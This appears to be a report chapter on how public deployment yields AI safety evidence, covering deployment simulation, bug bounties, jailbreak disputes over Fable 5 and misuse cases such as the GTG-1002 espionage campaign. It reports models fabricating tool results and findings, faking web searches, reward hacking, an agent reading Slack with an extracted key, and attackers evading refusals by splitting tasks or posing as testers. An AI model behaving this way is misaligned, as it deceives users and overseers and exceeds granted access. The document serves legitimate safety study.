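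To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly, although mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

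Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller check that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to 100 million conversations requires five.

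Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, which is the more serious limit for a withheld model. Their method corrects for the size of a test but not for its content. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use more capable models in new ways.

### Replaying real conversations

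OpenAI takes the test prompts from real use. In December 2025 its researchers called such tests production evaluations, and the company now calls the method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues sample recent conversations between users and the current public model, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades them for known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way.

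The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They did this after the model's release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The table gives six of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

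| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting something as true when its own reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
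| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools. It also predicted that the fake searches, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, would become rarer, but they became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for all the releases studied.

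Among forbidden-content forecasts where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, however, a forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 did about as well as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation is most useful when a model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

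To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own public conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less than these flaws, which engineers can fix.

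Replay also largely removes the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and for rare but severe ones it still relies on conventional tests and red-teaming. One-in-a-million failures are therefore still too rare for the method to measure, though a company with enough traffic and computing power could replay more conversations.

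### Simulating GPT-6 Astra's work

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change things as they work. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the responses of tools such as servers and file systems. It gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. In a trial with GPT-5.5, a judging model mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the judge did so only 11.6% of the time.

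OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, once with Astra and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded each run from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. A grade of 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of these cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

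Neither model received a grade of 4, which is given when an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate just below that bound would still mean more than 50 cases daily.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer grade-3 flags, so voiced awareness of the evaluation does not explain the improvement. Part of the improvement may instead be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. However, seriously destructive actions are usually visible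 without the reasoning.

OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about internal deployment, because the conversations came from its employees, who use Codex differently from customers. The company had to decide on public release without a comparable forecast for public coding work.

### Why replay depends on public use

Deployment simulation needs conversations, and the best ones come from people using a recent public model. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time. Two-year-old conversations are therefore still useful, and outside researchers can use them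 without access to a company's logs. But WildChat contains only chats, and nobody has shown that old records work as well for agents that run software or send messages.

A company that sells a weaker model while keeping its strongest one internal can still replay customers' conversations on the stronger model. It would learn how that model handles ordinary requests, which recovers some of the evidence that public use would have produced. But customers wrote those requests for the weaker model, and people adapt their requests to what a model can do. Few people would let a chatbot control a company's accounts for a week if it lost track of the task after an hour, so the weaker model's logs contain few such requests. The replay also tests only the stronger model's next reply, in a conversation where the earlier replies came from the weaker model, so it does not show how users would respond to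 the stronger model.

The good results so far come from neighbouring models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that they don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability. A company that releases nothing for several generations would face such a jump, because its latest public conversations would come from a model far less capable than the one it wants to test.

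Withholding a model also prevents its developer from comparing forecasts for public use with what happens. After the public used GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers could count cases of calculator hacking, and they learned that their forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. If a model is deployed only internally, the company can make that comparison for its employees' tasks, but it has no observed rate for the public.

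## Red-teaming and bug bounties by outsiders

Replaying old conversations helps a developer predict failures that ordinary users run into by accident, but it helps much less with flaws that appear only when someone looks for them. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, may never come up in a hundred million ordinary conversations. One determined person can still find it in an afternoon, and anyone who learns it can then use it at will. Its frequency in past traffic is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do.

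### Why a search differs from a sample

The chance that a search reveals a flaw depends on how many people are looking, how much they differ and how hard they try, whereas for a random sample it depends on the sample's size. If each searcher independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of N searchers finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^N, or 60% for 183 searchers, 82% for 339 and over 99.99% for 2,000.

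Searchers are rarely independent, though. Fifty specialists from the same few firms tend to try the same things, so each new one adds less. If finding a flaw takes a skill that one person in 10,000 has, a team of 50 will almost certainly lack it, while about 100 of a million users will have it. Payment also affects what people look for, since those who can earn $20,000 for breaking a model's chemistry and biology safeguards have little reason to spend the week on anything else. Some of the people probing a public model are criminals or rivals, who won't report what they find.

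### Who searches and what they can see

Before a launch, companies hire experts or invite government testers, who may get an unfinished model, weaker safeguards and help from staff. These testers usually work under confidentiality agreements, and the company decides what to publish. In an invited bounty, the company vets applicants and pays only those who succeed, typically by getting the model to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anyone may enter an open contest, but it usually runs for a short time and uses a demonstration version of the model.

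After release, anyone with an account can look for flaws in the product that customers use, on any subject and for as long as it is on sale, but they can't see how it works inside. For example, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* explains that Anthropic redirects sensitive Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who believes they have tricked Fable may therefore be reading another model's answer.

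Outsiders with ordinary accounts can also run the same test on rival products. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, did this for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. A tester under contract to one company would not normally get to publish that comparison.

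### Closed and open rounds on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has run both kinds of search on similar safeguards, so its record is the best available comparison. In August 2024 it and HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, announced an invite-only bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many forbidden questions. Anthropic then used a bounty to test a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

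Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and asked them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

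Anthropic then built a version that people could use. In the company's own tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The Decoder reported that they also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a public demonstration, which had eight levels with one forbidden question each.

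HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours. Four teams passed all eight levels by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000.

The closed and open rounds took a similar number of hours, but only the open one produced a universal jailbreak. The open round had a larger and more mixed crowd, but it also had an easier target, with a more permissive version of the classifiers and eight questions to beat instead of ten. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Still, participants in the open round took only a week to find a complete break in the version that Anthropic considered practical to run.

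Later rounds used invited experts for the hardest searches and relied on the public to report jailbreaks already in circulation. In May 2025 Anthropic finished another invite-only programme, moved its participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4, and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums, if they concerned biological threats. The standing programme pays on a sliding scale. According to Anthropic, one of its aims is to give outsiders a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

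In 2025, OpenAI ran biology bounties for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and then for GPT-5. Each offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one universal jailbreak. OpenAI vetted participants and required them to keep prompts, answers and findings secret, so the evidence these outsiders produced is private unless OpenAI publishes it.

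### An open contest on AI agents

Open contests have been most productive when testing agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, mostly attempts to plant malicious instructions in material the agent would read. More than 60,000, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules, such as by opening data it was not authorized to access.

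The organisers then turned the best attacks into a fixed test and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. So an open contest on public models also produces evidence about a model that was not included, because its developer can run the same attacks privately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes similar tests of Astra, meant to confirm that the model resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

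### Reports on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and company staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

Outsiders reported results almost immediately. A jailbreak specialist known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers had worked, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Only Anthropic has the logs that could show which model wrote each answer.

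0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells tools to test for them, ran its whole catalogue of known techniques against the model on launch day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. He doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the severity of the 11, and the government's order cut the testing short. But 0DIN has an interest in finding many jailbreaks, so the steep drop is reasonable support for Anthropic's claim that the safeguards had improved.

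The most consequential report came from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hall attributes the 12 June suspension to the publicity around Pliny, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to the government learning of Amazon's report. Anthropic is better placed to know because it reviewed the evidence with the government.

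Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. The company was defending its product, but Moussouris, an outside security expert quoted by Willison (2026), also thought the finding minor. She judged that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that a model unable to meet them would be worse at repairing code.

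Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding. The company opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. On 30 June it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Customers got the model back on 1 July.

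Some changes after release were unrelated to jailbreaks. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune on 10 June that Anthropic had dropped a policy that covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, one day after the model's public release. The company had also launched a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to let harmless requests through. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to delay general access by weeks or months. It took advice from experts inside and outside the company, whom it could have consulted without a release. In this case, release mostly changed when the work was done and who was affected by the errors in the meantime.

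### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

A finding that Anthropic and at least one independent expert considered minor thus helped to take a model away from all its users for almost three weeks. Anthropic blamed this partly on the lack of an agreed measure of severity, and in July it published a draft scale. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
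- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below it. If the jailbreak offers an attacker nothing new, the score is 0 regardless of the other answers.

One of the company's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would also score at or near 0.

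On this scale, a jailbreak is more severe the further the model is ahead of everything else on sale. For withheld models, this means that the most useful model to search for flaws is also the most dangerous to open to outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a framework with four factors very similar to the scale's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

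### Reports on GPT-6 Astra

Most of the public record of Astra's first weeks comes from OpenAI. On launch day, 3 September, the company said that internal tests, external testers and automated attacks had shown that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor. It also warned that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

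Six days later OpenAI amended Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that not observing failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. It credited no outside report in the change log. Critics may have prompted the correction, or OpenAI's staff may have noticed the problem, so it is weak evidence of what public use contributes. Fable 5's first days are much better evidence because they included a documented report, a dispute over its severity and a specific repair.

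### The reasoning disclosure of August 2026

In early July 2026, independent researchers found a weakness in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protected their models' hidden reasoning. These companies send the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so the provider doesn't have to store it. The researchers showed that someone holding the encrypted reasoning could recover the text. They told the companies before publishing their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August. By then, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

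The weakness endangered customers as well as providers. People had publicly posted logs containing the encrypted blocks, presumably believing nobody could read them. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an automatically generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the researchers recovered thousands of private items, including passwords and API keys. The researchers needed only ordinary access to find the weakness, which three of the best-funded AI companies had left open.

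Rivals had the same access as the researchers. OpenAI says a campaign to extract protected reasoning began on 1 July, in the same weeks as the researchers' tests, and that people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, were at its core. OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts before shutting the campaign down by 28 July. It described the weaknesses the researchers reported as related to those the campaign tried to use, but did not say how often the attempts succeeded.

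Public access therefore helped some people expose the flaw and others exploit it, and whether it did more good than harm depends on which effects one counts. If only the secrecy of the reasoning were at stake, a company that sold no access would have had nothing to repair, and the disclosure would be a weak argument for release. The leaked passwords are a stronger reason to value the disclosure, because they belonged to customers. But the flaw was in the system that delivers models, which a company's weaker public models may share with the one it withholds. A company that withholds only its best model could still receive such a report and apply the repair to both.

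### Whether paid testers could do the same

Much of what outsiders found in 2026 did not require public release. 0DIN needed only hours to run its catalogue, so Anthropic could have paid it to do so before launch. Amazon was already one of the partners with access to Mythos-class models, so its staff could have examined Fable's safeguards under the same arrangement. Developers can also expand paid searches. According to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026), OpenAI raised its maximum reward for software flaws to $172,000 in November. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* reports that OpenAI normally pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw and reserves the highest sums for exceptional ones.

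Those rewards cover flaws in the company's software, such as a way to read other people's conversations, and outsiders can look for these flaws whether or not the newest model is public. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI's systems. Evidence about how well a company could protect a withheld model from theft is therefore among the easiest to keep.

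Members of the public who probe a model are more numerous and varied than paid testers, and nobody sets their agenda. A bounty on ten biology questions will not uncover a hidden limit on AI research. Private testing also tends to stop or shrink at launch, while the public keeps searching, using techniques that did not exist when the contracts ended. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for current models. A company's budget matters less than its inability to know in advance whom to hire.

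How much this matters for a withheld model depends on the flaw. A jailbreak is dangerous because it lets strangers use a model for harm, and few strangers can use a withheld model, so the company loses little by not knowing about the jailbreak until it plans a release. Planted instructions matter even before a release, because an agent working inside the company also reads web pages and code that outsiders wrote. The contest on AI agents shows how many ways a crowd can find to plant them. A company that keeps outside testers away from an internal agent still has to protect it from anyone who can put text where the agent will read it.

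Open contests also partly answer the objection. Anthropic's 2025 challenge let the public attack new classifiers guarding a model already on sale. A company could test the classifiers it plans to use on a withheld model the same way, so that outsiders could copy only the older model's answers. It would learn whether the classifiers withstand attack, but not what attackers could get from the stronger model if the classifiers failed.

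### Proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure

Reports from outsiders are useful only if they reach everyone who can act on them. Amazon's finding reached the government, but Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the problem before ordering the restrictions on Fable 5. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where researchers have long reported vulnerabilities privately and published them after a repair. It recommends a standard form for flaw reports and rules for researchers. It also asks companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to pursue people who report in good faith. It calls for shared infrastructure that passes each report to every developer and user it may affect.

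Research on conventional software gives some reason to expect disclosure to produce results. In a 2010 analysis of software vendors, Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, cites that analysis and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which extended disclosure to flaws beyond security.

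The analogy is imperfect because a patch usually removes a software flaw, while fixing a jailbreak often blocks some harmless requests as well. Publishing a jailbreak early also raises its severity on Anthropic's scale, where a technique gets the lowest discoverability score if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The August disclosure came close to what Longpre and colleagues propose. The researchers reported the weakness to three companies, waited for them to act and then published. OpenAI shared its own findings with the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, and warned that similarly built systems might have related weaknesses. But the researchers had to know which companies to contact and could test only products they could query. A shared reporting system could send such a warning to every developer, including those with withheld models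 that no outsider can test.

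## Misuse observed in live traffic

When a criminal jailbreaks a deployed model and uses it, the company's logs record who wanted help, what for, which other tools they used and how far they got. A tester who finds a jailbreak reports it and stops, so testing doesn't produce this record. Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who asks, but not whether anyone will ask. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for biological weapons in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's cases cover seven kinds of harm, including break-ins, state surveillance, weapons software and distillation by rival developers.

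### Who misuses models and how far they get

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell had one copy write code, another do research and a third review the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. A test of the model could have measured how well it writes guidance code, but could not have shown that people who already had a rocket would use it this way, or how far they would get.

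People who misuse models also combine them with other tools. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Claude wrote the personas' messages. Another company's small model suggested replies to paid workers, who took the live video calls that Claude could not. A test of Claude alone would have shown only that it can play a role, which many legitimate products require.

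Live traffic also shows where misuse fails. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports a similar result. Some posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some accounts were more popular. Tests of GPT-2 in 2019 measured whether readers believed machine-written news, but by 2026 the harder problem for many propagandists was getting people to read it. The Russian-run operation that reached a wide audience in the Central African Republic used a radio station.

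The logs also show whether safeguards hold up against people who keep trying. A Chinese police academy student asked Claude to write a weekly report on people the state considered troublesome. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens to target. An Iranian user had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, then had more success by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks across separate sessions.

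### How companies detect misuse

A classifier flag can block an answer or start an investigation. Investigators then look for other accounts that share payment details, network addresses or reused prompts. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, covert access to models unavailable in their countries.

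A request often looks harmless by itself. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating text or modifying code, and says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. Outsiders also supply leads. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to the radio propaganda.

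Anthropic built Clio, described in December 2024, to find misuse that nobody has thought to look for. Claude reads a large sample of conversations and notes the topic of each without personal details. Clio groups similar conversations, Claude writes a summary of each group, and analysts read the summaries instead of the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts mass-producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Clio discards groups that are too small in order to protect privacy, so it is better at revealing common abuses than at revealing a lone person planning serious harm.

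Detection fails in several known ways:

- **Stolen access.** One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on other customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, so the attacks were mixed in with the owners' normal traffic.
- **Resellers.** A single account may serve many people. One that Anthropic investigated had more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.
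- **Missing records.** Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The virology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests.
- **Hidden context.** The dating studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing inside a conversation showed that users believed they were talking to a person.

Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. The virology platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was testing software that sent risky prompts to more permissive models from other companies, and Claude wrote much of the code. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

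### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In August 2025, Anthropic reported an extortion scheme, a North Korean job fraud, and ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills, all summarised in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). The extortionist let Claude Code choose which data to steal and analyse victims' finances to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

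In mid-September Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published its findings in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

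The operators wrote a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code. They told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. Claude scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved three steps: moving from scanning to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

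Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. The figure is the model's share of the work, not the share of the attack that was new or impossible without AI. The group relied mainly on free, widely available hacking tools.

The company had expected such abilities to develop, but not so quickly at this scale. It also learned that Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A test on a prepared target, where the tester knows the right answer, would measure the error rate but not how much the errors hinder an attacker who does not know the answer.

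Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyber misuse and building a prototype system for early detection of autonomous attacks. It described the campaign as a major escalation from the extortion case, in which it said humans had remained "very much in the loop". But in August it had stressed that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions in that case. The two operations probably did differ, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

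By September 2026 Anthropic had seen similar methods among spies, criminals and individual activists. One French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them linked to European politics, and built a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement by name. Other attackers used free software that reproduces much of the automation the GTG-1002 operators had written themselves.

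### What the regular reports add

OpenAI's reports on the same period were less alarming. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks and found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. Attackers mostly used ChatGPT for work they were already doing, such as writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and debugging malware. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2026 report, which also found that none of its operations relied on a wholly new technique but focused on how many people attackers needed.

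Some of OpenAI's findings were harder to predict. It estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It also found that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who similarly had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. OpenAI uses such findings to revise its detection systems, policies and how its models respond.

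In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* that state-backed hackers were using Gemini mainly to work faster and had not gained new abilities. That November, the group described malware that queried a language model while running on a victim's computer. It linked one such program, which got its commands from an open-weight Chinese model, to Russian military hackers. The group also described a user who got around Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking competition, much as the GTG-1002 operators had claimed to be testers. Google said it had used the findings to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers.

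In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, and scored its risk from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

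Attackers' skill and the number of techniques they used were both weak guides to risk, though investigators usually judge attackers by one or the other. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. The GTG-1002 group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet scored 100 because of how it linked them. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, and these scored about ten points above average. Anthropic changed its classifiers to look for such behaviour and began blocking some requests in real time. It routes work that could serve either attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals.

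Anthropic's classifiers blocked dangerous work on known pathogens, so one bird-flu researcher spent weeks using only the company's weakest models. But the classifiers did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning venoms and toxins, since that work could lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and they cannot determine an expert's intentions. These cases, which arose in public use, led the company to believe that only vetted users should have access to frontier biological capabilities.

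### What outsiders can check

These reports cover only detected misuse, so they miss skilled attackers who avoid notice. An increase in cases may mean more misuse or better detection. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in high-risk accounts, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic says its published cases are unusual. The reports can show that a type of misuse exists, but not how common it is.

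Anthropic came closer to measuring frequency when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many users it missed because they hid their identities by going through resellers.

The companies also choose what to publish, and some conclusions suit them. Anthropic ended its GTG-1002 report by arguing that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. That may be right, but the only evidence for it from this campaign is Anthropic's remark that its investigators used Claude to analyse the data.

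Attribution is hard to verify because the strongest evidence is in private logs. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 contains no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could search for. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group only as "likely" linked to China. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and some of the organisms to protect scientists it does not accuse of intending harm. This is reasonable, but it prevents anyone else from judging how dangerous the work was.

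Other cases have better support. The September 2026 report includes traces for many operations, and Microsoft had independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian group. OpenAI also found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that outside researchers had reportedly tied to phishing. Such outside evidence confirms that an attack took place and indicates who may have carried it out, but it rarely shows how much the model helped. For the Cambodian romance scam in its February 2026 report, OpenAI based its estimate of thousands of dollars a day on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and said it could not verify this.

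Each company sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described people using, or trying to use, models from another American lab. In one case, OpenAI and Anthropic had each exposed part of the same influence network, and OpenAI made the connection after reading Anthropic's report. If either company had kept its findings private, both might still have regarded the two parts as separate operations.

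Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the eight months, and it involved distillation. It credits the models' safeguards for the absence of cyber attacks in particular. But Fable was on general sale for little more than two of those months, and Mythos never was. Some attempts that began on Fable could also have been counted under Opus because of how Anthropic redirects sensitive requests.

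### Whether the evidence is worth the harm

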